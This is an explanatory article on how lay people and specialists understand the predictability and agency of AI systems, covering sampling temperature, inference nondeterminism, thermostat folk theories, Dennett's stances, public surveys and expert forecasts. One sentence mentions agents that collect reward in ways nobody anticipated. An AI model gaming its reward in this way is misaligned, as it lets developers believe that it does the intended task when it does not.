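# How people understand the predictability and agency of AI systems compared with ordinary technologies

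## How learned AI systems differ from ordinary tools, and what it means to predict them

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The best-known examples today are large language models (LLMs), which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and produce text by repeatedly choosing the next piece. People bring expectations to these systems based on their experience with older machines and, because chatbots answer in sentences, with other people. How useful those expectations are is a question for psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction. It also concerns philosophers because it involves concepts such as agency and belief.

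### Written rules and trained behaviour

The designer of a household thermostat decided that it should switch the furnace on when the room falls below the set temperature and off when the room is warm enough. That rule is almost a full specification, so anyone who knows it can work out what the thermostat will do at 17 degrees. If the thermostat does something else, it has a fault or a wrong setting. A pocket calculator does more, but the rules of arithmetic fix the right answer to every sum in advance, so a single wrong answer shows that the calculator is broken. People may carry this expectation of flawlessness over to other machines.

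People wrote the program code of an LLM too, but most of that code describes how to multiply and add very large arrays of numbers. The system's answer to a question about tax law depends on the values of those numbers, called weights, which nobody chose one by one. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes how training produces them. In pretraining, the model takes a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and returns a probability for each token that might come next. The training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next across a very large body of text. Developers then adjust the same weights further, using example answers to instructions and human judgements of the model's replies. The weights stay fixed once training ends. The product people use also has standing instructions, filters and perhaps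 a search tool around the model, so two products that share one model can behave quite differently.

None of this produces a document that states what the system should do for each input. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that argues for a research field of that name, lists two basic difficulties with general-purpose AI: there is no specification to verify the system against, and nobody expects it to work on every input. Developers find out what the system does by testing it, and tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

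Average scores from such tests are a poor guide to whether a system will succeed on a particular occasion. The paper imagines six systems for driving cars that each succeed 62.5 per cent of the time overall. One does worse on more winding roads and another in thicker fog, so a passenger can judge whether to get in by looking at the map or out of the window. Two others have failures that follow no simple pattern with either winding roads or fog.

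### Three meanings of "predictable"

Someone who calls a machine unpredictable may mean that it gives different outputs for the same input, or that nobody can work out from its design what it will do. They may also mean only that they themselves cannot tell what it will do, regardless of what an engineer might know.

A system is deterministic if the same input and internal state always give the same output. Its behaviour is derivable if someone who has the design can work it out without running the system. Predictability, strictly, is how well a particular person can say beforehand what the system will do, so it depends on the person as well as the system.

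People easily assume that all three go together in a thermostat, and they carry that assumption over to AI. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) asked 20 online workers what it means to feel able to predict an AI system. One described determinism, answering that the system follows rules, so "given a certain input it should always produce the same output". The same worker added that the system would become more predictable with experience, which is about the person rather than determinism.

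A learned system can be deterministic and still surprise its makers. An image classifier typically involves no chance once training is over, so it gives the same photograph the same label every time. Its makers may still discover that it has been reaching correct labels through some irrelevant feature of the pictures. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* mentions such "Clever Hans" effects, named after a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to its questioner's cues. The paper also lists agents that collect reward in ways nobody anticipated and language models that produce fluent falsehoods. A deterministic system can behave in any of these ways, and will do so again when given the same input.

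Behaviour that nobody can derive may still be easy to predict. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an LLM that sorts social media posts into political and non-political ones. The LLM has hundreds of billions of weights, yet most people could guess how it would classify a given post, because they can make the same judgement themselves.

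In their experiment, 1,250 people saw a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. Without being told anything about the algorithm, they had to predict which of two new posts it would rank higher. They did best when the algorithm followed a concept that came readily to mind, was coherent, and was applied much as they would have applied it themselves. Some of the algorithms that met these conditions used LLMs. When a condition wasn't met, accuracy fell to near chance, even for algorithms as basic as counting certain terms. For example, ranking posts by their first-person pronouns takes only a few lines of code, but the order will seem senseless to a reader who doesn't think of pronouns. The results suggest that an algorithm with simpler code isn't necessarily easier to predict. They don't show that LLMs in general are easy to predict, because choosing between two posts is a much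 narrower task than predicting a chatbot's reply.

People can also misjudge how well they are predicting. Schuff and colleagues borrow a distinction from statistics between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having seen too little of a system, and aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance in the system itself. More experience reduces only the epistemic kind. They developed a six-item questionnaire to measure how well people feel they can predict a system, and used it with 200 people and a program that labels the sentiment of texts. When the researchers made the program more random, participants' predictions got worse, but their feeling of predictability did not fall. Explanations of the program's output changed that feeling but not the accuracy of the predictions. The feeling was still somewhat correlated with correct predictions, but asking users whether a system is predictable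 looks like a poor way to find out how random it is.

### Why a chatbot's answers vary

Much of the chance in a chatbot is there on purpose. At each step the model computes a score for every token that could come next. A short piece of code turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token according to them, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. If z_i is the score of token i, the usual formula for its probability is

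p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the system can choose. Suppose only three tokens are in play, with scores 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
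| T = 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| T = 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

(Some rows don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.) The model passes over the most likely option in about 33 draws in 100 at T = 1, and in about 13 at T = 0.5. Even at the lower setting, other options are likely to appear in a reply, because a reply takes many draws. Over twenty choices like this one at T = 0.5, the model would pick the most likely option every time in only about 6 per cent of cases. Each time it picks a different option, its later scores also change, because it computes them from the text so far.

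Lin therefore insists on distinguishing the distribution a model has learned from the particular sample a user sees. A person who judges the system by a single reply has seen only one draw from that distribution. The temperature isn't part of what the model learned either, so the same weights can produce varied or monotonous output depending on the temperature setting.

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the system takes the token with the highest score. The same prompt can still produce different answers on shared servers, because the server processes many users' requests together and the number of requests in the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give slightly different scores. When two tokens are nearly tied, that small difference can change which one is chosen.

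That explanation comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. The company's researchers sent Qwen3, an open LLM, the same request to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were the same for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical.

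Operators can thus make a model's outputs deterministic if they accept slower processing. In a test on a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab measured 26 seconds for a batch of work with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with an improved version of the deterministic software. The developers of SGLang, a program for serving LLMs, soon built on the fix, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. Besides batch size, differences in hardware, software and numerical precision can also make outputs diverge, as Yuan et al. (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

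The fix makes only a limited difference to users, though. Nobody could have predicted those thousand identical texts by inspecting the model's weights, and the practical way to learn what it would write was still to run it. Even before the fix, a user who only wanted Feynman's date of birth would have got the same answer every time.

### Mental models and folk theories

Ordinary machines confuse their owners too. A mental model is a person's working idea of a system, used to predict what the system will do and decide how to use it. It need not match how the system works inside. A folk theory is an informal, often incomplete belief about how a system works, of the kind people hold without technical training. The classic study of folk theories of a device is Kempton's *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986), which is about the thermostat. Kempton calls such beliefs "folk" because groups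 share them and acquire them from everyday experience or from one another. They count as "theory" because they are abstract enough to apply to many similar situations, and because people use them to make predictions and guide their actions.

Kempton interviewed householders in Michigan and inferred that they held two theories of how a thermostat works. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the temperature of the room and turns the furnace on and off to keep it even. In the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat the furnace puts out, as a tap controls the flow of water. A well-educated man in his thirties, whom Kempton calls Bill, gave the clearest version of the valve theory, comparing turning the dial to stepping on the gas pedal. The furnace actually runs at a constant rate, so setting the dial far above the desired temperature keeps it running longer but doesn't warm a cold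 house faster.

It is unclear how many people think like Bill. Of the 12 people Kempton interviewed in detail, two gave the full valve theory and at least three more gave part of it. In a Welsh study of 38 households that he cites, 62 per cent thought that turning the thermostat up full would warm a cold house faster. Among 43 students in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 24 and 46 per cent would have turned the dial past the temperature they wanted, depending on earlier questions about similar situations. From this limited evidence, Kempton estimated that 25 to 50 per cent of Americans used at least part of the valve theory.

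He also had automatic records from houses in New Jersey. In one house, somebody moved the dial at least hourly whenever the household was awake, as a person would when balancing heat coming in against heat leaking out. But he never interviewed that household, and he concedes that a domestic quarrel over the temperature could produce the same record.

Later British work supports the general point more strongly than it supports Kempton's exact pair of theories. *Case studies of mental models in home heat control* again found distinct and inaccurate ideas of how home heating works, and some accounts of the thermostat fitted Kempton's feedback theory. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* followed the radiator settings in 47 flats for a year and found that about a quarter of the households hardly touched the controls. When people leave a device alone, records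 of use can't show which theory they hold, if any.

The valve theory is wrong about the mechanism, but several of its implications are right. It correctly implies that a higher setting burns more fuel, though the reason is that a warmer house loses more heat through its walls. It implies that people should turn the dial up in colder weather, which is sensible in many houses because the outlying rooms cool down. Someone who comes in from the cold will also feel comfortable sooner with the dial set high for a while, because the walls and furniture warm up more slowly than the air.

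One informant's husband, who held the feedback theory, wrongly concluded that turning the heat down saves nothing because the furnace must later reheat everything in the house. Although he understood the thermostat, he had no concept of heat loss. Kempton concludes that a theory that is good for designing thermostats may not be the best one for using them.

Bill's theory was also hard to change. During the interview he worked out a partial feedback theory to explain why his parents' furnace came on by itself at night. Seven months later he said he had soon forgotten it and had probably gone back to his old habits. He called himself ignorant about thermostats throughout, although he had a complete account of how they work and rules for using them.

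People can settle an argument about a thermostat by opening the case and finding a switch that is either on or off. An LLM contains billions of numbers, and researchers can so far interpret only parts of what these do. This may be why Lin finds folk theories of LLMs among researchers and policymakers as well as lay people, in slogans such as "just autocomplete". Lin also notes that one person can hold an informal account and a technical one at the same time.

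### Physical, design and intentional stances

The people who talked about the thermostat as if it were a person were those who held the feedback theory, which engineers accept. "She'll kick off automatically", a Michigan farmer told Kempton, who inferred that such speakers picture a little person with a hand on the switch. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had by then put this way of talking to serious use. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) and *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describe three "stances", or strategies for predicting what a thing will do.

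Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its material and the laws of nature. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Someone taking the design stance ignores the material and assumes the thing will do what it was designed to do. Anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring from its setting, without knowing whether it contains springs or chips. The prediction holds only while the clock works. In Dennett's example, if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, we have to return to physics to predict what it will do.

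Predicting something from the intentional stance takes more steps. A person decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. The standard example is a chess computer. A player might reason that the computer won't take her knight because it knows it would then lose a rook and doesn't want to.

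Dennett was already claiming in 1971 that the best chess computers had become too complex for their own designers to predict from the program. Following the instructions through by hand would work in principle and was hopeless in practice. What an opponent could still do was ask which move would be best and expect that one. So here was a machine that need involve no chance, whose moves nobody could in practice derive, and which a good player could nonetheless predict fairly well. The choice of stance was for Dennett a practical one: the same person could take the intentional stance as opponent, the design stance as redesigner and the physical stance as repairman. (Whether success with the intentional stance entitles anyone to say that the machine really "believes" things is a separate dispute.)

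Predictions from the design stance fail when the machine breaks down. Dennett points out that predictions from the intentional stance also fail when the machine works exactly as built but was designed badly, because the stance assumes that the design suits its goal. This hardly matters with a thermostat. Dennett says that it turns off the boiler once it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough, but its specification is so short that the talk of belief adds nothing to the prediction.

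Predicting an LLM's output from the physical stance would mean doing all the arithmetic, which is the same as running the model. The design stance supports a few predictions, such as that a model without a search tool won't have last week's news, but it can't be used to predict the answer to a particular question. That leaves most users with the intentional stance. They assume the chatbot has "read" the question and "wants" to help, so they expect a useful answer. This often works. But a chess player knows what the computer's program aims at, whereas an LLM's training favoured probable text and replies that human raters preferred, either of which can be false. A user who asks for a reference may therefore get a plausible one to a book that doesn't exist.

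## Surveys and interviews on what the public thinks AI is and how it works

When a chatbot cites a book that doesn't exist, the user may think that it lied, that someone put a bad entry in its files, or that it strung together words that looked likely. Which explanation comes to mind depends on what the user thinks a chatbot is. In polls, most people choose descriptions of how chatbots work that would fit older software, but many answers about what chatbots are like would fit a person.

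### Looking up, reciting or guessing

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research, a polling firm, surveyed 2,301 US adults. The Institute wrote mainly about attitudes to AI but released the whole dataset. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an academic's blog post, reports the answers to the questions about how AI works.

Most respondents knew what a chatbot is for, with 86 per cent choosing writing and answering questions with text over options such as playing video games, controlling robots and managing spreadsheets. Far fewer could say what a chatbot does when someone asks it a question. The table shows the answers they chose and what each would imply about a wrong answer.

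| What the chatbot is doing | Share choosing it | What a wrong answer would then mean |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% | An entry is wrong, or the system fetched the wrong one |
| Guessing what words should come next, from learned patterns | 28% | The likely words were false, and nothing need be broken |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% | The script has a bad reply, or none that fits |
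| Passing on what a human in the background writes | 6% | The person made a mistake |

The four shares add up to 100 per cent, so people who had no idea weren't counted separately, even though 42 per cent of the sample had never used a chatbot. Random guessing would give the next-words answer 25 per cent, only slightly less than the 28 per cent it received. But respondents can't all have been guessing, because the database and human-writer answers would then have received similar shares.

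Two-thirds of respondents chose the database or the script, and in both cases the reply exists before anyone asks the question. A chatbot that worked this way would be an ordinary technology, because it would always give the same reply to the same question, and anyone who could read its files would know the reply in advance.

Regular users did no better. Among them, 27 per cent chose the next-word description and 44 per cent chose the database description, both well within sampling error of the figures for the whole sample. This isn't so surprising, because a user sees a question go in and an answer come out, which fits all four descriptions.

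People did somewhat better on how AI systems learned to write. 39 per cent chose the correct answer, that the systems read huge amounts of text, while 33 per cent chose rules written by programmers and 23 per cent chose people typing in answers to millions of questions. On this question, graduates and frequent users were more often right, and older people leaned towards the programmers' rules. At least 11 per cent of the sample must have chosen the correct answer here but not the answer about next words on the other question. They may have thought that the system stores the text it read and looks things up in it.

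Fifty-one per cent of respondents knew that "hallucination" means that an AI makes things up. Another 21 per cent thought it means that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18 per cent that too many questions overwhelm it. The blog post concludes that half the public doesn't know AI can invent things. That slightly overstates the result, since someone who has caught a chatbot confidently inventing a court case may never have heard the technical term for it.

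### How good is the answer key?

Some of the "wrong" answers are partly right. By August 2025 the leading chatbots could search the web, and in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,153 US adults that month, 65 per cent said they came across AI-written summaries above search results at least sometimes. "It looks things up" is a fair description for somebody who mainly encounters AI through these summaries. The "exact answer" part is still wrong, because the system retrieves pages and the model then composes a reply from them token by token.

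The "right" answer also omits the later training on example answers and human judgements, which is much of the reason a chatbot answers a question instead of merely continuing the text. Lin counts "just autocomplete" among the folk theories of LLMs, yet the survey marks a similar answer as correct. The 23 per cent who thought that people typed in answers were partly right, because people do write example answers for the later training, but they were wrong about the scale and role of that writing. I think the answer about programmers' rules is harder to excuse, because although developers do write standing instructions for their chatbots, the chatbots don't learn to write from them.

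It may be more useful to ask which of each picture's predictions are correct, as Kempton did with the thermostat. The database picture works well for well-known facts. Thinking Machines Lab's thousand runs on Richard Feynman, for example, all gave the same date of birth. But it does not predict the reference to a nonexistent book, because a database without a matching entry should return nothing.

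*How do people think AI works?* argues that picturing a chatbot as a database probably leads people to trust it too much. This is plausible, but the post doesn't compare trust between people who chose the database answer and everyone else. Evidence from Britain also casts some doubt on the claim. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and asked how far they trusted various sources on six topics. Respondents trusted online search more than chatbots on all six. For health, 82 per cent trusted search at least somewhat, compared with 67 per cent for chatbots. People who mistook a chatbot for a search engine ought to trust the two about equally. Perhaps the British public is better informed than the American one, or perhaps many people who pick "database" in a poll don't hold the idea firmly enough for it to affect what they trust.

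### Human traits

*Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reports a January 2025 survey of 500 American LLM users by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. In the survey, 49 per cent of respondents thought the models they use are smarter than themselves, including 26 per cent who said "a lot smarter", while 20 per cent thought the models were less smart. People could call a model smarter without seeing it as a person, as they might with an encyclopaedia, but other answers are harder to interpret that way. Of those surveyed, 32 per cent said the model they use most seems to have a sense of humour, 11 per cent that it seems to express sadness, and 7 per cent that it seems to respond jealously.

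Rainie also reports that 39 per cent thought their main model shows the capacity to think and reason at least some of the time. This figure depends heavily on the wording. In the questionnaire that the Imagining the Digital Future Center published, people could answer that the model does this much of the time (14 per cent), some of the time (25 per cent) or "at least a small amount of the time" (31 per cent). Counting the last group raises the figure to 69 per cent. The question was also whether the model "acts like it" thinks and reasons, and a person could say yes to that about a chess computer without believing that it actually thinks.

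On one question about a stronger sense of agency, 40 per cent of respondents thought models were likely to develop their own identity and goals within the next ten years, and 42 per cent thought this unlikely. Because the question was about the future, the answers are a poor guide to how many people think models already have their own goals.

Users who regularly speak with a model aloud were more likely to see human qualities in it. Of these users, 82 per cent felt that it acts as if it understands them, compared with 53 per cent of those who never have spoken conversations. For thinking and reasoning, the figures were 79 and 51 per cent. A realistic voice may well have this effect, but people who already feel understood also have more reason to talk. Regular voice users were also more often young and had less schooling, so the survey can't establish which explanation is right.

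British users seem less inclined to describe chatbots as human-like. Among people who use chatbots at least weekly, Enock and Margetts found that 45 per cent called the interaction slightly human-like, 36 per cent moderately so and 5 per cent completely so, while 12 per cent said it was not at all human-like. Most (87 per cent) mainly got their replies as text. The national difference should be treated cautiously, because the questions were different and the British sample came from an online panel whose members were unusually familiar with the technology. In that sample, 93 per cent had used an LLM, compared with 58 per cent in the UK in 2026, according to an Ipsos study for the BBC that Enock and Margetts cite.

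In a 2024 survey, Colombatto and Fleming asked Americans about consciousness in LLMs. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, an article that compares how people judge animals and AI, most participants attributed at least some phenomenal consciousness to LLMs, meaning that there is something it feels like to be one. "At least some" groups people who suspect a slight degree of consciousness with people who are convinced of it. Perhaps surprisingly, people more familiar with AI attributed more consciousness to it. Together with the Searchlight figures, this suggests that people can spend a lot of time with chatbots without learning how they produce a reply, and perhaps come to see more of a mind in them.

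In a University of South Carolina (2025) survey of 1,009 US adults, 42 per cent said they would trust a clearly machine-like AI more in everyday life, while 29 per cent chose one that communicates more like a human. The remaining 29 per cent saw no difference.

### Metaphors for AI, and how they changed

Multiple-choice questions give respondents the ideas they choose from. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, avoided this by asking people to complete the sentence "AI is like…" with the best metaphor for how AI works. They recruited a new group of about 1,000 Americans in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. After removing answers that ChatGPT appeared to have written, they had 11,790 metaphors. They used software to group these by similarity of meaning, then merged the groups by hand into 20.

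No single picture of AI dominated. The most common were a tool such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10 per cent), a brain (10 per cent) and a search engine (9 per cent), followed by assistants and robots (8 per cent each), computers (7 per cent) and libraries (5 per cent). Less common answers included a genie, a child, a teacher, a friend and, for 1 per cent, a god. Only 57 people called AI a thief, and they also reported low trust in AI and little wish to use it. Fewer than one in six people volunteered a search engine or a library without being offered the option, whereas the Searchlight figures suggest that nearly half the public has a database in mind.

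The mixture also shifted over the period. Friends, teachers and assistants became more common, and computers and search engines less so. To measure how human-like a metaphor is, Cheng and colleagues used a language model that estimates which pronoun belongs in a sentence. For "AI is a teacher", the program compares the probability of "he" or "she is a teacher" with that of "it is a teacher". The score is

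A = log [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ]

and a metaphor counts as anthropomorphic if A is above zero. The share of such metaphors rose by 34 per cent over the period. A similar measure of warmth, based on how close each metaphor lies to words such as those for kindness or coldness, rose by 41 per cent, and competence fell by 8 per cent.

This is good evidence that people's language changed, but weaker evidence about their beliefs. The pronoun test depends on the noun a person uses, so anyone who says "assistant" gets a human-like score, even if they only mean that AI saves time. Companies were also selling products as "AI assistants" in those months, and some respondents may have just repeated the term. Since the respondents were new each month, it is unknown whether individuals changed their minds or why.

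The metaphors are somewhat related to attitudes. Age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in trust between respondents, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21 per cent. Warmth and competence contributed most to this increase, and human-likeness contributed less. Women, older people and people of colour gave more anthropomorphic metaphors on average. Women trusted AI less than men did, while older people and people of colour trusted it more than younger and white respondents did.

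### Two pictures in one head

The Elon figures show that many people who use LLMs to look things up also see them as acting as if they think. Of the users who were asked, 68 per cent said that they use LLMs to find facts quickly, "like a search engine", and 69 per cent said that their model acts at least a little as if it thinks and reasons. At least 37 per cent must therefore have said both, give or take sampling error. With the stricter 39 per cent figure for thinking and reasoning, the minimum overlap falls to 7 per cent, which is within the error. However, people can use an LLM like a search engine without believing that it is one.

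Some of Cheng's respondents compared AI to both a database and a person in a single sentence. One thought AI was as "if google pretended to be a human and just spit back the top answers". Another described it as a librarian who can recite what is in every book on the shelves, and a third as a robot that "tries to think" but has no feelings. I think these descriptions are coherent, because respondents use the database to explain where the answers come from and the person to explain what it is like to ask for them.

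*The Embodied Hijack*, an article on why people respond to AI as they do, cites a systematic review of research on artificial agents, which found that users consistently attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledge don't have them. They did so most reliably when the system produced language and reacted to what they said. Similarly, the chess player in Dennett's example talks about what the computer "wants" while knowing that it is running a program.

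*"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), an interview study of what people are willing to tell chatbots, found three accounts of how ChatGPT produces a reply. Some participants described it as a "super searcher". Others described a "stochastic parrot", a system that predicts words from patterns, and one of them mentioned "a big block of vectors". Four participants described only a message going off somewhere and an answer coming back, and one of them called the process "some kinds of magic I don't know".

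These ideas can affect how people use chatbots. One participant believed that users' conversations go into ChatGPT's knowledge base, which would be a good reason not to share secrets with it. *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) is based on 21 interviews about chatbots that connect to other services. Participants had a simpler and more consistent picture of ChatGPT with other companies' add-ons than of Google's Gemini with Google's own services. They also trusted the ChatGPT arrangement more and worried about it less, which suggests that a simple picture can be reassuring whether or not it is accurate.

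Interview samples are small and often not very representative of the public. Brachman and colleagues studied what users know, and want to know, about an "agentic" chatbot, which can act on a user's behalf as well as reply. According to *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025), all 24 participants came from a large international technology company. They are likely to have heard how these systems work, so an idea common among them may be rare elsewhere.

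### What people can report about their own ideas

The participant who spoke of magic would have had to choose one of the four answers in the Searchlight survey, and would then have seemed to have a theory. A survey can also miss a theory that someone does have. Kempton's informant Bill thought he was ignorant and would probably have chosen "don't know" if he could, even though he had a full theory of the thermostat. An interviewer can catch both mistakes by asking further questions, but those questions can also prompt new ideas, like Bill's short-lived second theory.

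People may also be wrong about how they treat a machine. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which people treated computers like other people without realising that they saw them as human-like. Partly for this reason, they collected metaphors instead of asking people directly. Answers to "does it understand you?" may therefore not reliably predict who says please to a chatbot or feels hurt by one. The people in these polls also hadn't necessarily just used a chatbot, and ratings given straight after a conversation may differ.

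Self-report is much more dependable for comparing groups or months than for estimating absolute numbers, because when everyone is asked the same question, its quirks affect all the answers alike. The rise in human-like metaphors and the finding that regular users did no better on the database question are both comparisons of this kind. The jump from 39 to 69 per cent on thinking and reasoning shows how undependable the absolute numbers can be.

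*Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2025) studied people using dialogue systems that help them find information. Users held various conflicting ideas about these systems, and how well their ideas matched the system directly affected whether the conversation succeeded. When the researchers changed the system's behaviour to fit what users already expected, without explaining anything to them, conversations became more efficient and succeeded more often.

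## What specialists believe and how well they forecast AI behaviour

Whether expertise helps depends on what the expert is trying to predict or explain, and a person can be good at one task and poor at another. Someone who builds LLMs knows that a chatbot doesn't look its answers up in a database, but that alone doesn't tell them what it will write about tax law. A researcher might forecast aggregate performance, such as how many problems in a test the best system will solve next year. A user with an unusual request wants to know what one particular model will do with it. An engineer looking into a wrong answer wants to know what mechanism produced it.

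### Four short descriptions of an LLM

Specialists and technology writers have their own simple pictures of LLMs. Perhaps the best known is the "stochastic parrot", which repeats patterns of words with some randomness. Lin recounts that the phrase began as shorthand for a broad critique of the size of language models, the origin of their data and the harms of human-like text. The claim that models join words together without reference to meaning was only one part of that critique.

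People who think of an LLM as a parrot will rightly expect fluent falsehoods, but they are likely to underestimate what a model can do once developers connect it to other software. Lin cites GeneGPT, which lets an LLM query genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on genomics questions, while LLMs without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. Another system, AlphaEvolve, uses an LLM to propose solutions to mathematical problems and a program to test them. It improved on the best-known solutions to several of 67 problems, which is hard to do by repeating what people have already written.

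The writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. JPEG is an image format that saves space by discarding detail, so the comparison explains why an LLM gets famous facts right and fills in obscure ones with something plausible. Chiang also wrote that anyone looking for an exact sequence would find only an approximation, but Lin notes that LLMs sometimes reproduce famous passages and boilerplate word for word. The comparison also explains little about how an LLM summarises a new contract that a user pastes in.

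The programmer Simon Willison had that sort of task in mind in *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a “calculator for words”* (2023), which advised people to stop treating LLMs as search engines and give them text to summarise, rewrite or extract facts from. The calculator comparison correctly implies that a model is more dependable when the facts are in the prompt. It isn't fully dependable even then. Willison had caught two chatbots adding invented details to text that should have come entirely from search results.

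Andy Baio pointed out that calculators always give the same answer to the same sum. Anthony Bucci objected that a calculator has a well-defined set of uses and well-understood behaviour, and a chatbot has neither. Bucci's objection is more serious, because even repeatable output can be hard to predict.

Others describe an LLM as a simulator that can continue a text in the voice of almost any character, with the helpful assistant as one role among many. Lin holds a version of this view, calling LLMs simulators of discourse and task performance. Someone who sees LLMs this way won't be surprised when the same model argues both sides of a case, or when a small change to the prompt changes its apparent personality.

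Developers produce the assistant by changing the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. The simulator picture can mislead people into thinking that the assistant is separate from a neutral model underneath. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that avoids certain political topics partly because of its weights and partly because of filters in the company's app, so running it outside the app removes only some of the censorship.

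### Lin's six misconceptions

Lin argues that such slogans usually start from something true and stretch it too far. His taxonomy lists six misconceptions:

- LLMs are just next-token predictors.
- They produce the average of the internet.
- They only memorise their training text.
- They remember everything about a user, or nothing.
- The later training is a removable filter on a neutral core.
- They think like people, or understand nothing at all.

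Willison suggested that a model might average every opinion in its training data, which is close to the "average" misconception. In response to this general idea, Lin says that bland answers usually result from product choices, such as a low temperature or cautious standing instructions.

The taxonomy is probably most useful for prediction when it comes to memory. Lin distinguishes between what training stored in the weights, the text the model is currently processing, and records the product keeps elsewhere. Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a nut allergy. The conversation doesn't change the weights, but the model can use the information while the message stays within its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Next month, it can use the information only if the product saved it separately and puts it back into the prompt. Someone who knows this can predict when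 the chatbot will "forget" and knows what to ask the company about privacy.

The article argues from examples and doesn't test whether people who learn its distinctions predict chatbots any better. Some of the statements it criticises are also true. The publisher SAGE warns authors that LLMs could reproduce chunks of existing text without citation, and Lin accepts that this happens but thinks the warning distracts from more common problems, such as uncredited paraphrase. His claim that LLMs lack human-like understanding is philosophically disputed, so a specialist could reject it without making a technical mistake.

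### Researchers and the public on subjective experience

On some questions, specialists and the public give similar answers. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults. The survey defined subjective experience as having a point of view of one's own, with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure or pain. Some respondents estimated the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by specified dates. The table gives the median answers, along with the probability that respondents assigned to such a system never existing.

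| | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

Other respondents received probabilities and gave a year for each. In both groups, the median year for a 50% chance of such a system was 2050. When Dreksler and colleagues combined the two kinds of answer, they found no significant difference between the groups' overall forecasts, although the public was significantly more likely to say "never".

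The groups resemble each other partly because each contains so much disagreement. The researchers' mean probability for 2024 was 12 per cent and their median was 1 per cent, so a minority must have given quite high figures. Researchers and the public differed more on what subjective experience is for. Most of the public thought an AI would need it to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books, but there was no task on the list that most researchers thought required it. Members of the public may therefore be more likely than researchers to take an AI therapist's competence as a sign that it has feelings.

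Nobody can yet check these forecasts against outcomes, so they show only what specialists believe. Specialists can also misjudge one another's views. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), experts in AI research and policy guessed that their own group's median estimate of the chance of digital minds by 2040 would be 32 per cent, but it was 50 per cent.

### Forecasts of test scores

Forecasts of how well AI will do on standard tests are easier to check. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, who were either experts in various fields or "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers are now known. Both groups underestimated AI. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July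 2025. Experts had given an 8.6 per cent chance of this happening by then, and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across that question and three on AI benchmarks, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

All four outcomes were higher than most people expected, so anyone more optimistic about AI would have scored better, whether or not they understood it. The experts' knowledge of AI may also have helped them here. Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

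The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one set of the problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a post by the institute, concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A reader commented on the post that the set contained only 15 problems, so the score amounts to five solved.

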